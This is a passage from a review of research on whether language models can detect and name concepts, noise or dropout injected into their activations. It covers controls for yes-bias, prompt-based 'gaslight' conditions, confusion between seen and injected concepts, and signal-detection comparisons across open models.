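Next, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, so Qwen wrote its answer without further steering. They counted an answer as naming the injected word only if it contained that exact word, because they had found the grader too permissive.

Stopping the steering at the end of the question hardly changed how often the model detected an injection. Detection was slightly higher at some layers when steering continued into the answer, but the difference was not statistically significant at layers 20, 45, 60 and 75. Without continued steering, the model mentioned the injected concept much less often at layers 50 to 90. So for injections in the later half of the model, the change that leads it to answer "yes" has already happened by the end of the question, but naming the right concept depends largely on steering during the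 answer.

At layers 20 to 40, however, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. This range includes layer 30, where detection was best, and the layers where the researchers are most confident that detection is real. At these layers, whatever leads Qwen to the right word must carry over from the question. This could happen even after the injection stops, because the attention heads still read the activations at earlier positions, which the injection changed. The experiment therefore separates detection from identification at later layers, but not at layers 20 to 40, which matter most.

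### Early wrong guesses and late right ones

The last experiment measured how soon Qwen named a concept. It covered injections at layers 20 to 35 and strengths 5 and 6, with five trials per setting. Wrong guesses such as "apple" appeared on average about 12 words into the answer. Correct names came later, after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 for injections at layer 35.

For one setting (layer 35, strength 6), the researchers also had a grader read 2,915 answers a little at a time and record when it became clear whether Qwen was claiming to detect a thought and whether it named the right one. In many answers, the first token already showed whether Qwen was claiming to detect a thought. Wrong guesses about what was injected came next, and correct guesses came last.

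Lederman and Mahowald conclude that Qwen quickly gives its default guess unless the steering is strong enough to displace it, which takes time. By the 43rd word, the model has written a few sentences under the influence of the injection. Its word choice may have drifted towards the concept, and it may then have inferred the answer from its own text, which would fail Lindsey's requirement that the route from the injected concept to the report be internal. But a model slowly working out a faint signal would also name the concept late, so the timing alone can't rule this out.

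### What "content-agnostic" means

Lederman and Mahowald conclude from these experiments that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect that something happened but not what it was. They also claim, more strongly, that a model names the right concept only because steering makes it tend to talk about that concept. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour.

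The hypothesis allows some injections to be easier to detect than others. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B detected "trees" on 97% of trials and "monuments" on none. In a related test, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked three smaller models which position it was. The models chose correctly on 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% expected by chance. With random vectors of the same size, they did worse than chance. So detection depends heavily on the direction of the injection, but a model could detect some directions more readily than others and still be unable to identify the injected concept.

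Work on the models' internals supports the separation between detecting an injection and naming the concept. In Gemma, Macar and colleagues found a group of components that normally make the model answer "no" and that an injection switches off. When they reset these components to their uninjected values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. But in forced identification, where a prefill supplies the "yes", Gemma still named the right concept on 46.2% of trials, compared with 57.7% before the reset. Some of the components that feed into this group respond to particular topics, such as geology for "granite", but their signals all contribute to the same yes-or-no decision.

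Singh and colleagues regard this split as separate from their own objection, which is about what detection itself consists in.

### How steering alone can supply the right word

A model chooses its next token by giving each candidate a score and converting the scores into probabilities. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(bread) / P(apple) = exp(s(bread) − s(apple))

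Suppose that the model has already written "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and the next word will be a noun. Without an injection, "apple" has a score of 9 and "bread" a score of 4, so "apple" is exp(5), or about 150, times as likely. If injecting a "bread" vector adds 3 points to the score of "bread", "apple" is still about 7 times as likely and the model will usually get the answer wrong. If it adds 7 points, "bread" becomes about 7 times as likely as "apple", and the model will usually get the answer right without having to recognise that it has a thought about bread.

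The real effect is more complicated than the example, because every layer after the injection transforms the vector. But the same mechanism accounts for both the apples and the correct names. It also explains why Macar and colleagues found that Gemma completes the supplied sentence correctly more often when the injection comes in a later layer. A later injection leaves fewer layers to transform the vector before it affects the scores.

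*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) has a clear case of naming without detection. Researchers injected a concept while Mamba-3 and Nemotron read the question, then supplied the "yes" and the start of the sentence. The injected word became the most probable next token for 49 of 101 concepts in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron. For example, "lightning" ranked 18,967th in Mamba-3 and 25,338th in Nemotron without the injection. The paper notes that this doesn't establish spontaneous detection, since the models never had to decide whether anything had happened.

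### Whether naming ever goes beyond steering

If steering alone makes a model name the injected concept, the model should name it about as often when the question has nothing to do with injected thoughts. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Did I See It or Think It?*, using models that process images as well as text. They showed each model a blank grey image and injected one of 150 concepts while it answered. In one condition, they asked whether it had an injected thought and what the thought was. In the other, with the same injection, they asked only for the main object in the image and the first word that came to mind.

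| Model | Detected an injection | Detected it and named the exact concept | Named it when asked for any word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Four of the five models named the concept less often when asked about thoughts than when asked for any word. Qwen3-VL-8B is the plainest example of detection without content, with the highest detection rate in the table and almost no correct names. (A sixth model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, did not follow the instructions for the second condition.)

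Gemma is the exception. It was about nine times as likely to name the concept when asked about thoughts, and it was right in roughly 70% of the cases where it reported an injection. It gave only 3 false positives in 972 trials. A push that worked equally well for every question could not produce this difference, but the injected concept also competes with different answers depending on the question. On the scores above, the top-scoring answer to "the first word that comes to your mind" might be 9 points ahead of the injected concept, while the top-scoring guess at the injected thought is only 3 points ahead. The same push would then fail on the first question and succeed on the second, without the model recognising the concept.

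A further experiment on Gemma suggests that naming doesn't depend on detection even there. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found a direction that pushes the model towards saying "yes" to the question about injection. When they added it with no concept present, Gemma claimed an injected thought on up to 83% of trials and named concepts such as "apple" and "happiness". When they changed the format so that Gemma had to say whether it detected an injection before describing the image, it stopped reporting injected concepts. With the push towards "yes" added, Gemma reported them again on 80% of trials, and on 34.7% it detected the injection and named the exact concept, so the concept had been available even when Gemma didn't report it.

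The weaker half of Lederman and Mahowald's hypothesis, that a model can detect an injection without knowing its content, therefore has good support from several models. The stronger half, that correct names come only from steering, is less well supported and still has to explain Gemma and the early layers of Qwen, where stopping the injection did not reduce correct names. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, in *Latent Introspection* (2026), also found that a Qwen model could often pick the injected concept from a list after the injection had ended, though it did far better with "programming" and "truth" than with "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can have lasting effects on what a model says without the model recognising that the injection caused them.

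In a stricter comparison, researchers could stop the injection before the answer, then give the model the same half-finished sentence to complete after each of two questions, one about its injected thought and one about, say, a word the researcher has in mind. If steering alone explains the answers, the injected concept should appear about equally often after both questions.

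## Control experiments on what a yes answer shows

A model can correctly answer "yes" when a concept has been injected, even if it can't name the concept. Steering explains the yes less easily than it explains a correct name. But a correct yes doesn't have to come from introspection. The vector might push the model towards "yes" whatever the question. The model might detect that something is odd, but not that the oddity is in its own activations. Or it might confuse an injected concept with something in its input. Researchers have tested these possibilities by changing the question, the prompt or an accompanying image.

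### A push that ignores the question

Researchers call the scores that a model gives its candidate words logits. A yes-or-no answer depends on the difference between two of them:

L = logit(yes) − logit(no)

If the model chooses only between these two words, the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + exp(−L)), which is 50% when L is zero.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured L in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 32 layers. They told the model that they might inject a thought at a particular sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and added a vector at that sentence's tokens only. Then they asked whether it had detected a thought. For comparison, they injected the same vectors while asking factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" If the model detects the injection, L should rise more on the detection question than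 on the factual one:

net signal = (change in L on the detection question) − (change in L on the factual question)

At the strongest setting, L rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual questions, a net signal of −0.03. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the net signal averaged −0.01, and the two changes were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.999). Without the factual questions, the result would have looked like successful detection, because the model's accuracy at the strongest setting was 97.3% after adjustment for its usual preference for "no", compared with 50% by chance.

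The 97.3% accuracy reflects how consistently the injection moved the scores, not how often the model claimed a detection. Without an injection, L averaged −3.96 on the detection question, which gives "yes" a probability of about 2%. Adding 3.19 brings L to −0.77 and the probability to about 32%, so on average the model still favoured "no". When Hahami and colleagues injected at layer 8 or later, L fell slightly on both kinds of question. The shift did not depend on the question, and it was a yes-bias only in the earliest layers.

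One researcher has since made the same comparison on 14 open models from five families. The average net signal was again close to zero (+0.013, 95% confidence interval −0.138 to +0.163), but the models differed widely, from +4.14 for a small Qwen model to −2.83 for a larger one. The size of each shift depended largely on how firmly the model had answered before the injection. Injections tended to pull L towards zero, so a firm "no" moved towards "yes", and a firm "yes" to a question such as "Is the Earth round?" moved towards "no". A model that normally denies an injection could therefore seem to detect one because the vector made it less certain.

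Lindsey's control, which counted how often Claude answered yes to unrelated questions, could have missed a weak bias toward yes caused by the injections. Suppose that L, the log-odds of "yes", is −9 on a factual question and −2 on the detection question, and that an injection adds 5 to both. The probability of "yes" rises from 0.01% to 1.8% on the factual question and from 12% to 95% on the detection question. A researcher who counted answers would conclude that the model detected injections and had no bias toward yes, even though the injection raised L equally on both questions. Lindsey's result therefore rules out only a bias strong enough to overturn firm answers.

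The larger open models don't seem to fit this explanation, however. Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* used the logit lens, which reads off the next word a model would favour if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It examined trials in which Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B denied an injection that had taken place. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without the injection, but later layers lowered them. On factual questions, an injection left the odds at or below their normal level in most layers, whereas a general push towards "yes" or towards uncertainty should have raised them.

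### Finding the altered sentence

Hahami and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B a task in which a bias towards "yes" could not help. They showed it ten sentences, injected a vector into one of them and started its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", leaving the model to supply only the number. They injected the vector into each sentence in turn, so a model that always gave the same number would be right 10% of the time.

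With an injection at layer 2, the model chose the right sentence on up to 88% of trials. Accuracy was 76% at layer 3 and 65% at layer 4 with the settings that Hahami and colleagues report, and it fell to chance or below from layer 11 onwards. In a related task, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They also swapped the strengths to cancel out any preference for one sentence. The model was right up to 83% of the time, where chance was 50%, and it did better when the strengths were further apart.

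Attention heads could supply the information for the answer. In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, Hahami and colleagues measured how the injection changed where each head attended. In layer 3, all 32 heads increased their attention most to the injected sentence on every trial. The model's answer formed over many more layers. The logit lens showed the correct number on 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. A late injection leaves too few layers for the answer to form. The effect of the vector also fades as the signal passes through the network.

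Hahami and colleagues call this partial introspection, but they attribute it to the general machinery the model uses to process ordinary text. The best injections were in the first few layers, which suggests an even more modest reading. The residual stream there still mostly represents the words themselves, so adding a vector may be much like altering a word, and finding the affected sentence could resemble finding a misprint. The results show that the model can compute the place and relative size of a disturbance, but not that it represents the disturbance as a change to its own state.

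### Hands, a cow and another model

Factual questions are also an imperfect comparison because they come without the announcement that half of the trials will contain an injection. That announcement might itself make a steered model more likely to say yes.

Lederman and Mahowald therefore kept the announcement and changed its subject. In one version, the experimenter claims to be able to give the model the sensation of having hands and says this will happen on half the trials. When the researchers injected concepts at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen reported 29% of the time that it could feel its hands. In another version, the experimenter says that Donald Trump will inject thoughts into a cow's mind on half the trials. At the same setting, Qwen said yes, he was doing so, on 16.3% of coherent trials. Without an injection, it always said no.

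These rates are high for absurd claims, so a bias toward answering yes must account for some of Qwen's correct answers about injected thoughts. But Qwen reported injected thoughts at the same layers more often, roughly 30% to 60% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald take the difference as evidence that Qwen has some access to its own state.

But the order of the rates could also reflect how plausible the claims are. An experimenter with access to the model's internals can inject a vector but can't give the model hands. If L starts closer to zero for the plausible claim, the same push will produce more yes answers to it. A better control question would be about something equally plausible that the model has no way of knowing.

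Lederman and Mahowald came close to this by asking Qwen about another model. They showed it a transcript of the usual conversation between a researcher and some other model, then asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into that model. Qwen had no evidence either way, so its frequent yes answers at many layers point to yes-bias at those layers. At some early layers, it said yes much less often about the other model than about itself. In an earlier version of their paper, they interpreted this gap as evidence of "direct access", meaning that Qwen was reading its own state rather than inferring an answer from other clues.

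They lost confidence in that interpretation when they tested the effect of prompt length. The question about another model came after a long transcript, while the question about Qwen itself was short. So they wrote long versions of the question about Qwen, which presented the transcript as a conversation with "yourself" and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into Qwen. With these prompts, Qwen reported injections in the early layers about as rarely as it had for the other model, even when the question referred to its "current internals", so the gap seemed to come from the length of the prompt rather than which model it asked about.

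They also tried a short prompt about a second model, called "Chat". Qwen claimed to detect thoughts in Chat far more often than it had with the long transcript, but often less than in itself. This gap supports direct access, but the prompt gave Chat an unfamiliar role in the conversation, and small changes in wording had already changed the results a lot.

Yes-bias therefore explains the yes-or-no result in Llama 3.1 8B, but only part of the result in Qwen. It is also a poor explanation for the result in Gemma 3 27B. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected concepts while asking Gemma 100 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and it never switched to yes.

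### An odd state without an injection

Even a model with no yes-bias might be reporting only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, an injection is the only unusual event, so "my activations were altered" and "something is odd here" are true on the same trials. His results can't show which of the two a yes answer reflects.

Singh and colleagues separated these two possibilities with what they call the "gaslight" condition. Before the usual question, they told the model at length that it was obsessed with a concept such as sushi, that it must bring sushi into every response and that the answer to everything is sushi. They did not change its activations. If the model specifically detects interventions on its activations, it should report an injection after a vector is added but not after this prompt, whereas if it only detects that something is odd, it should report an injection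 in both cases.

They began with a two-way choice, in which the model could say only that there had been an injection or that there hadn't. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false positives and a fair number of detections, but they often reported an injection after the gaslight prompt too. Three other models gave these rates of claiming an injection:

| Model | No intervention | Injected concept | Gaslight prompt |
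|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma is the most striking case. It claimed an injection more than four times as often after the gaslight prompt as after a real injection, even though it had a perfect record on ordinary trials, which would normally count in favour of introspection.

The two-way choice may make the models look worse than they are. A model that had read a page of instructions about sushi did not have the option of answering that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. "You injected a thought" is a fairly reasonable description of what had happened, particularly as the prompt puts "thoughts" in quotation marks.

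So Singh and colleagues added a third option. They told the models that on a third of the trials they would inject a thought, on a third they would manipulate the prompt, and on the rest they would do nothing. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | Answered "control" | Answered "injected thought" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
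| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the gaslight prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After an injection, Llama was about equally likely to name the injection or the prompt as the cause. After the gaslight prompt, it most often answered that nothing had happened, although the evidence was plainly visible, which is poor performance even for a general detector of oddity.

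The table gives weak evidence that Llama could partly tell the interventions apart. Among its answers that reported any intervention, 52% named an injection when there had been one, compared with 38% after the gaslight prompt. This difference may not be reliable, because results varied greatly between concepts (the standard deviation for the 40.2% figure was about 15 percentage points). With another wording, Llama performed near chance and tended to choose "injected thought". Qwen3-32B mostly answered "control", Qwen2.5-72B almost always did, and Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B also failed to separate the two interventions.

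Singh and colleagues conclude that success in a two-way test is not evidence that a model detects interventions on its activations. They don't conclude that these models lack introspection, and they expect researchers could train a model to pass the three-way test. Like other outside researchers, they could not run the test on Claude. Llama 3.1 70B did best with an injection at layer 2, far from the two-thirds depth at which Opus 4.1 did best, so the two models may have been relying on different abilities.

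Noticing a state is also different from knowing what caused it. A person can notice that they feel anxious without knowing whether the cause is coffee or an exam. Similarly, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model might monitor its own states well and still be unable to report whether a vector or a prompt produced them.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

The gaslight test is weaker than Singh and colleagues' standard for introspection, which requires both privileged access to information that isn't in the input and second-order computation. In second-order computation, the model produces its report from a representation about another of its representations, such as "my normal state was altered" or "I guessed that answer".

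Some experiments don't even establish privileged access. Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to predict the labels of new ones. The model did well, but this doesn't establish that it had access to its own activations, because the labels were related to the meaning of the sentences, such as whether they described unethical behaviour. When Singh and colleagues broke this link by deriving the labels from an arbitrary direction in the activations, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

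Researchers also used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, to test how much could be predicted from the input alone. In another study, models had to predict how strongly their own knowledge would compete with a false statement in the prompt, choosing from three levels. On one of the two measures, Llama was right 46% of the time and Gemma 48%. Probes given only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them in context, reached 50% and 57%. So the models could have done the task without examining their own states.

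Concept injection avoids this problem, but it does not show second-order computation. Every layer of a language model takes the activations of earlier layers as input. A model also relies on its activations when it judges the sentiment of a film review, and nobody would call that introspection.

The fixed rule that Singh and colleagues imagine, which reports a change whenever the activations grow too large, illustrates the difference. It compares the norm of a state, meaning the length of its activation vector, with a threshold. Suppose that a normal state has a norm of 10 and the threshold is 12. If researchers add a vector of length 8 at right angles to the state, the new norm is

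√(10² + 8²) = √164 ≈ 12.8

and the rule correctly reports the change. Its report is accurate, depends on the internal state and uses information that isn't in the prompt. Yet the rule needs no representation of the state as a state, or of the change as a change.

Researchers could expose such a rule by changing the example. If the same vector pointed directly against the state, the norm would fall to 2 and a model using the rule would miss the injection. The model would also report an injection that never happened if an unusual prompt raised the norm to 13. Singh and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, which separate the proposed meaning of an internal signal from the cue that triggers it.

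They suggest two further kinds of evidence. A signal that means "my processing is abnormal" should respond to several kinds of abnormality. The model should also use the signal for something besides answering the question, such as expressing less confidence in its other answers. Neither would prove that the signal is second-order, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. But a model that met both conditions would be harder to explain as a simple detector that triggers a particular sentence.

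### Seen or thought

A model can also identify a concept correctly but mistake where it came from. In psychology, reality monitoring is the ability to distinguish what one perceived from what one imagined. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested for it in their image-processing models by varying the image and the injected concept independently. They had the model fill in three fields: SEEN, for the main object in the image; INJECTED, for whether a concept had been injected (yes or no); and THOUGHT, for the injected concept. They stated in the prompt that an injected thought was separate from the image.

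They scaled each vector to the activations it was changing, so at a strength of 0.2 the vector was a fifth as long as the activation vector at that point. They counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection, named the concept under THOUGHT and did not also list it under SEEN. They accepted close matches to the concept's name.

With a blank grey image and an injection strength of 0.2, Gemma 3 27B succeeded on 34.7% of trials. But on 22.7% of trials it listed the injected concept as something it could see. Stronger injections made this error more common. It never happened at a strength of 0.1, and it happened on 51% of trials at 0.4.

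When the image contained a real object, Gemma usually named the object correctly, but it reported an injection on only 15.3% of trials, down from 44.7% with the grey image, and its success rate fell to 2.7%. Photographs had a similar effect. For the concepts in that experiment, the success rate was 41.7% with a grey image and 1.9% with a photograph of something else.

The opposite confusion also occurred. With a paraphrased prompt and no injection, Gemma reported an injected thought on 93% of pictures of objects. It gave "temptation" as the thought for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog, which are reasonable associations with the pictures. InternVL3.5-8B made the same kind of mistake with the standard prompt.

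Small changes to the prompt altered where the model said a concept came from, even when they caused no false positives. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues removed the sentence that distinguished thoughts from the image, Gemma's success rate fell from 34.7% to 10.0%, and it listed the injected concept as visible on 65% of trials. Neither version of the prompt produced a false positive in 62 trials without an injection. The absence of false positives therefore doesn't show that the model can tell an injected concept from a visible one.

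The researchers also derived vectors from pictures and injected them at the image's tokens. When they did this at layer 21, Gemma reported seeing the concept on nearly half of the trials and almost never reported an injection. Random vectors injected at the same positions, but at a higher strength, led Gemma to report an injection on up to 46% of trials without making it see any particular object. So Gemma could flag a meaningless disturbance in the image tokens but tended to accept a meaningful one as part of the picture. This is consistent with the idea that its yes answers reflect how badly something fits its context, though the comparison is rough because the injection strengths differed.

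The same injections affected ordinary descriptions, in which the prompt didn't mention thoughts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma for captions of 108 photographs while injecting an object absent from each. The object appeared in 87% of the captions, and in none without the injection. In one example, Gemma described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

### Restoring the correct report

To find out how a visible object suppresses reports of an injected thought, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the activations at the image's tokens with those from a grey image, starting at different layers. Starting at layer 15 brought the success rate back to 33.3%, almost as high as if Gemma had seen only grey. The rate stayed below 3% when they started at layer 25 or later, and Gemma reported the injected concept as visible on 69% to 77% of trials. By then, the parts of the model that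 produce the answer had apparently received enough information from the image for the model to treat the injected concept as something seen.

Pushing Gemma towards "yes" had restored its reports when the prompt asked about the injection before the image, but the same push didn't work with a prompt adapted from Lindsey's. It raised yes answers to 39%, but only 2.7% of trials were successes, and Gemma still listed the concept as visible in 49% of trials.

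A missing report can therefore have at least two causes. With one prompt, the concept was available but Gemma didn't report it as a thought. With the other, Gemma had already treated the concept as part of the image, so making it say "yes" did not correct that mistake. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues caution that these patterns don't prove that separate circuits are involved. They ran the interventions only on Gemma, and the effect of a visible object varies by model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a visible object raised the success rate from 6.7% to 16.0%.

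### A test that could rule out all three

To rule out yes-bias, researchers would need a control question that matches the detection question in length, framing and plausibility. The model would also need to answer "no" to both questions about as firmly before the injection. A short question about another model is the closest available match. Researchers should compare the changes in L as well as the number of yes answers.

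They would also need trials on which the prompt alone makes the model's state unusual, with a separate answer for that case, and random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. To test for confusion of source, they would have to vary the visible text or image independently of the injection and ask about the two in both orders. The injection should end before the answer begins, so that it can't directly supply the words. The explanations would then predict different answers:

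| Explanation of a correct yes | Asked about another model after an injection | Gaslight prompt, no injection | Image of a familiar object, no injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-bias | Claims an injection | Denies an injection | Denies an injection |
| Sensitivity to oddity | Denies an injection | Claims an injection | Denies an injection |
| Confusion of source | Denies an injection | May claim an injection | May claim an injection |
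| Detection of changes to its own activations | Denies an injection | Denies an injection | Denies an injection |

If a model gave the answers in the last row and still reported real injections, it would have passed a much harder test than any yes-or-no experiment with ordinary control trials. But it might be relying on a mechanism that detects only the effects of concept vectors. To find out, researchers would have to change its activations in ways that don't involve a concept.

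## Noise, dropout, quantization and temperature

Steering alone can make a model name an injected concept. Changes that carry no concept, such as random noise in the activations, avoid this confound. Noise doesn't push the model towards any topic, so if the model reports a disturbance, the word didn't come from the noise. Noise could still make the model answer yes more often, or favour one answer over another by accident, so these experiments need controls too.

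Noise, dropout, quantization and temperature changes are substrate perturbations, which alter a model's machinery or how it runs without introducing a concept. Researchers have tested whether models can report noise and dropout in their activations, reduced precision in their weights from quantization, and the temperature setting that controls how randomly they choose words.

### Two kinds of random change

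Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested eight open models from six families, with 8 to 36 billion parameters. Dropout sets some of the numbers in an activation vector to zero and enlarges the rest. If x is one of the numbers and p is the dropout rate, then

x′ = 0 with probability p

x′ = x / (1 − p) with probability 1 − p

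Gaussian noise adds a random amount ε to every number, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation σ:

x′ = x + ε

Noise and dropout both leave each number unchanged on average. With dropout, the average of x′ is (1 − p) × x / (1 − p), which is x. Dropout changes large numbers more than small ones and leaves zeros at zero, because the typical size of its change is |x| × √(p / (1 − p)). Noise changes every number by about the same amount. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the vector (4, 0, 1) might become (8, 0, 0), while noise might change it to (4.3, −0.6, 1.2).

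Engineers use dropout during training to stop a network from relying too heavily on any one activation, and they normally switch it off afterwards. According to the models' documentation, none of the eight was trained with dropout or Gaussian noise.

Fornasiere and colleagues changed the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in every layer, but only at the tokens of one sentence in the prompt. They then supplied the words "The answer is:" and took the most probable next token as the model's choice. Each experiment had at least 1,000 trials.

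### Finding the disturbed sentence

In the easiest task, a model read two copies of a sentence from Wikipedia, labelled A and B, and had to say which one the researchers had perturbed. With no perturbation, accuracy was at chance, except that Olmo 3.1 32B started below chance because it often answered "neither" when the perturbation was weak. Once the perturbation was strong enough, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%.

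The perturbation might simply draw a model's answer towards the disturbed sentence, whatever the question. To check this, the researchers perturbed one of two sentences on different topics and asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the right answer on half of the trials. Suppose that the disturbance decides the answer on a fraction f of trials and the model otherwise answers correctly. Its accuracy is then

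accuracy = 1 − f / 2

At 95% accuracy, f is 10%, far too low to explain perfect performance on the original task. For each model, Fornasiere and colleagues found a range of strengths at which it detected the perturbation but still scored at least 95% on the easy questions. For Qwen3-32B, the dropout range was 18% to 54%. They used only these ranges in the later experiments.

Like Lindsey's unrelated questions, the question about animals has a clear answer, so this control could miss a weak bias towards choosing the disturbed sentence. A question with no right answer, such as which sentence the researcher had typed first, would be a stricter control.

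Perturbation might also make a sentence look like unlikely text. A model assigns probabilities to the words it reads, so it could pick out the sentence with less probable words without detecting anything about its activations. Fornasiere and colleagues compared the probability of the second sentence with and without the perturbation, and in most models the perturbed version was more probable. They suggest that the prompt had led the models to expect a perturbed copy. The result rules out a simple search for improbable words, but a model could still be detecting activations that look unusual for that layer and position, a possible mechanism the researchers also suggest.

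The result also held when the setup changed. Most models reached 90% accuracy with sentences only three tokens long, and they still succeeded when the prompt did not announce any perturbation. Perturbing only the first third of the layers worked slightly better than perturbing all of them.

### How much a correct location proves

Information about where a disturbance occurred spreads through a language model even before training. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the tokens of one of them. Half of the vectors represented concepts and half were random. The researchers then compared the model's answer about which sentence had been altered with that of a linear probe, which read the activations at the last token of the prompt. Guessing at random would be correct 11.1% of the time.

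| Stage of training | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 37.2% | Not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A network with random weights has learned nothing about sentences or about itself, yet the probe found the altered sentence more than three times as often as chance. Attention heads carry traces of the disturbance to later positions whatever their weights. In three other untrained networks, with stronger random vectors and no question in the prompt, a probe still found the sentence on 21.5% of trials after 256 more tokens.

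To answer correctly, a model therefore only needs to learn to map this trace to the right label. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success at finding the sentence does not imply a wider ability to inspect internal computation, although they don't rule out introspection. They also used very strong vectors, four times as long as a typical activation vector, and the results depended heavily on the layer. Injecting at layer 6 instead of layer 0 reduced the released model's accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%.

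Fornasiere and colleagues also saw accuracy rise late in training with dropout and noise. Olmo's accuracy stayed around chance for most of pretraining and improved only in the last checkpoints, well after the model could answer the easy questions about content. It performed above chance without post-training, whereas Lindsey's base models failed his combined test of detection and identification.

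### Noticing a change in one sentence

Fornasiere and colleagues then showed each model a single sentence and asked it whether a perturbation had been applied. When there was none, every model said yes at most 12.6% of the time. At the highest usable strengths, most models said yes at least 66.0% of the time with dropout and at least 95.9% with noise.

We can put these rates into the formula for sensitivity. For a model that reaches these hit rates with a false positive rate of 12.6% or less,

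d′ (dropout) ≥ z(0.660) − z(0.126) ≈ 0.41 + 1.15 = 1.56

d′ (noise) ≥ z(0.959) − z(0.126) ≈ 1.74 + 1.15 = 2.89

The lower bound for Claude Opus 4.1 with injected concepts was 1.05. The comparison is rough, because Opus also had to name the concept and the noise was as strong as the models could tolerate. But it shows that open models can distinguish disturbed from undisturbed trials quite well when they don't have to identify content.

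To test for yes-bias, the researchers applied the same perturbations and asked 12 other questions. When the answer was no, as with "Is that sentence written in French?", no model said yes more than 17.1% of the time, and six of the eight never exceeded 6.4%. The models could not know the answers to four of the questions, such as whether a coin the researcher had flipped landed on heads. On these questions, their yes rates mostly reflected their usual preferences, which differed between models.

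The coin question is a better control than a factual one because it leaves the model free to lean either way. It still isn't a perfect match, because the control prompt said only that a question would follow, while the detection prompt told the model to pay attention to how it processed the sentence. The controls also leave open whether the models were detecting a change to their activations or just something odd. A version of Singh and colleagues' gaslight test could help settle this.

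Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Olmo 3.1 32B did less well at this task. Olmo could locate a perturbation with high accuracy but rarely reported one. The researchers repeated the test at each stage of its training. The base model answered at chance. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, Olmo said yes more often as the perturbation grew stronger. The next stage, which trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, made it say yes less often, including to the unanswerable questions. In signal detection theory, this means that the training raised the threshold c and left d′ unchanged. A model that denies a change may therefore have information about it but require more evidence before saying yes.

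### Telling dropout from noise

Naming the type of perturbation is much harder. When the models had to choose between "dropout" and "noise" without any examples, most did better than chance overall, but their accuracy often fell as the perturbation grew stronger. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate with both types as the strength increased.

The results for Qwen3-32B look poor at first, because it nearly always answered "dropout":

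| Applied | Correct at the weakest setting | Correct at the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 95.8% | 99.0% |
| Noise | 4.4% | 14.5% |
| Average | 50.1% | 56.8% |

The averages hide most of the improvement because Qwen strongly preferred the answer "dropout". Assuming it always gave one of the two answers, its d′ for telling the perturbations apart rose from about 0.02 to 1.27. With the synonyms "masking" and "jitter", it had almost no preference and identified noise correctly on 86.7% of trials.

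This task brings back a version of the original confound. Noise carries no concept, but it might happen to make a model favour the word "noise" over "dropout". If such accidents were common, noise should also make the model favour one word over the other in unrelated pairs. Fornasiere and colleagues tried 50 other pairs of labels with the two Qwen models, including "X" and "Y", "vanilla" and "chocolate", and "rotation" and "permutation". None produced the double rise seen with both the correct labels and their closest synonyms. If we treat these 50 pairs as a random sample, an unrelated pair would produce the double rise at most about 6% of the time.

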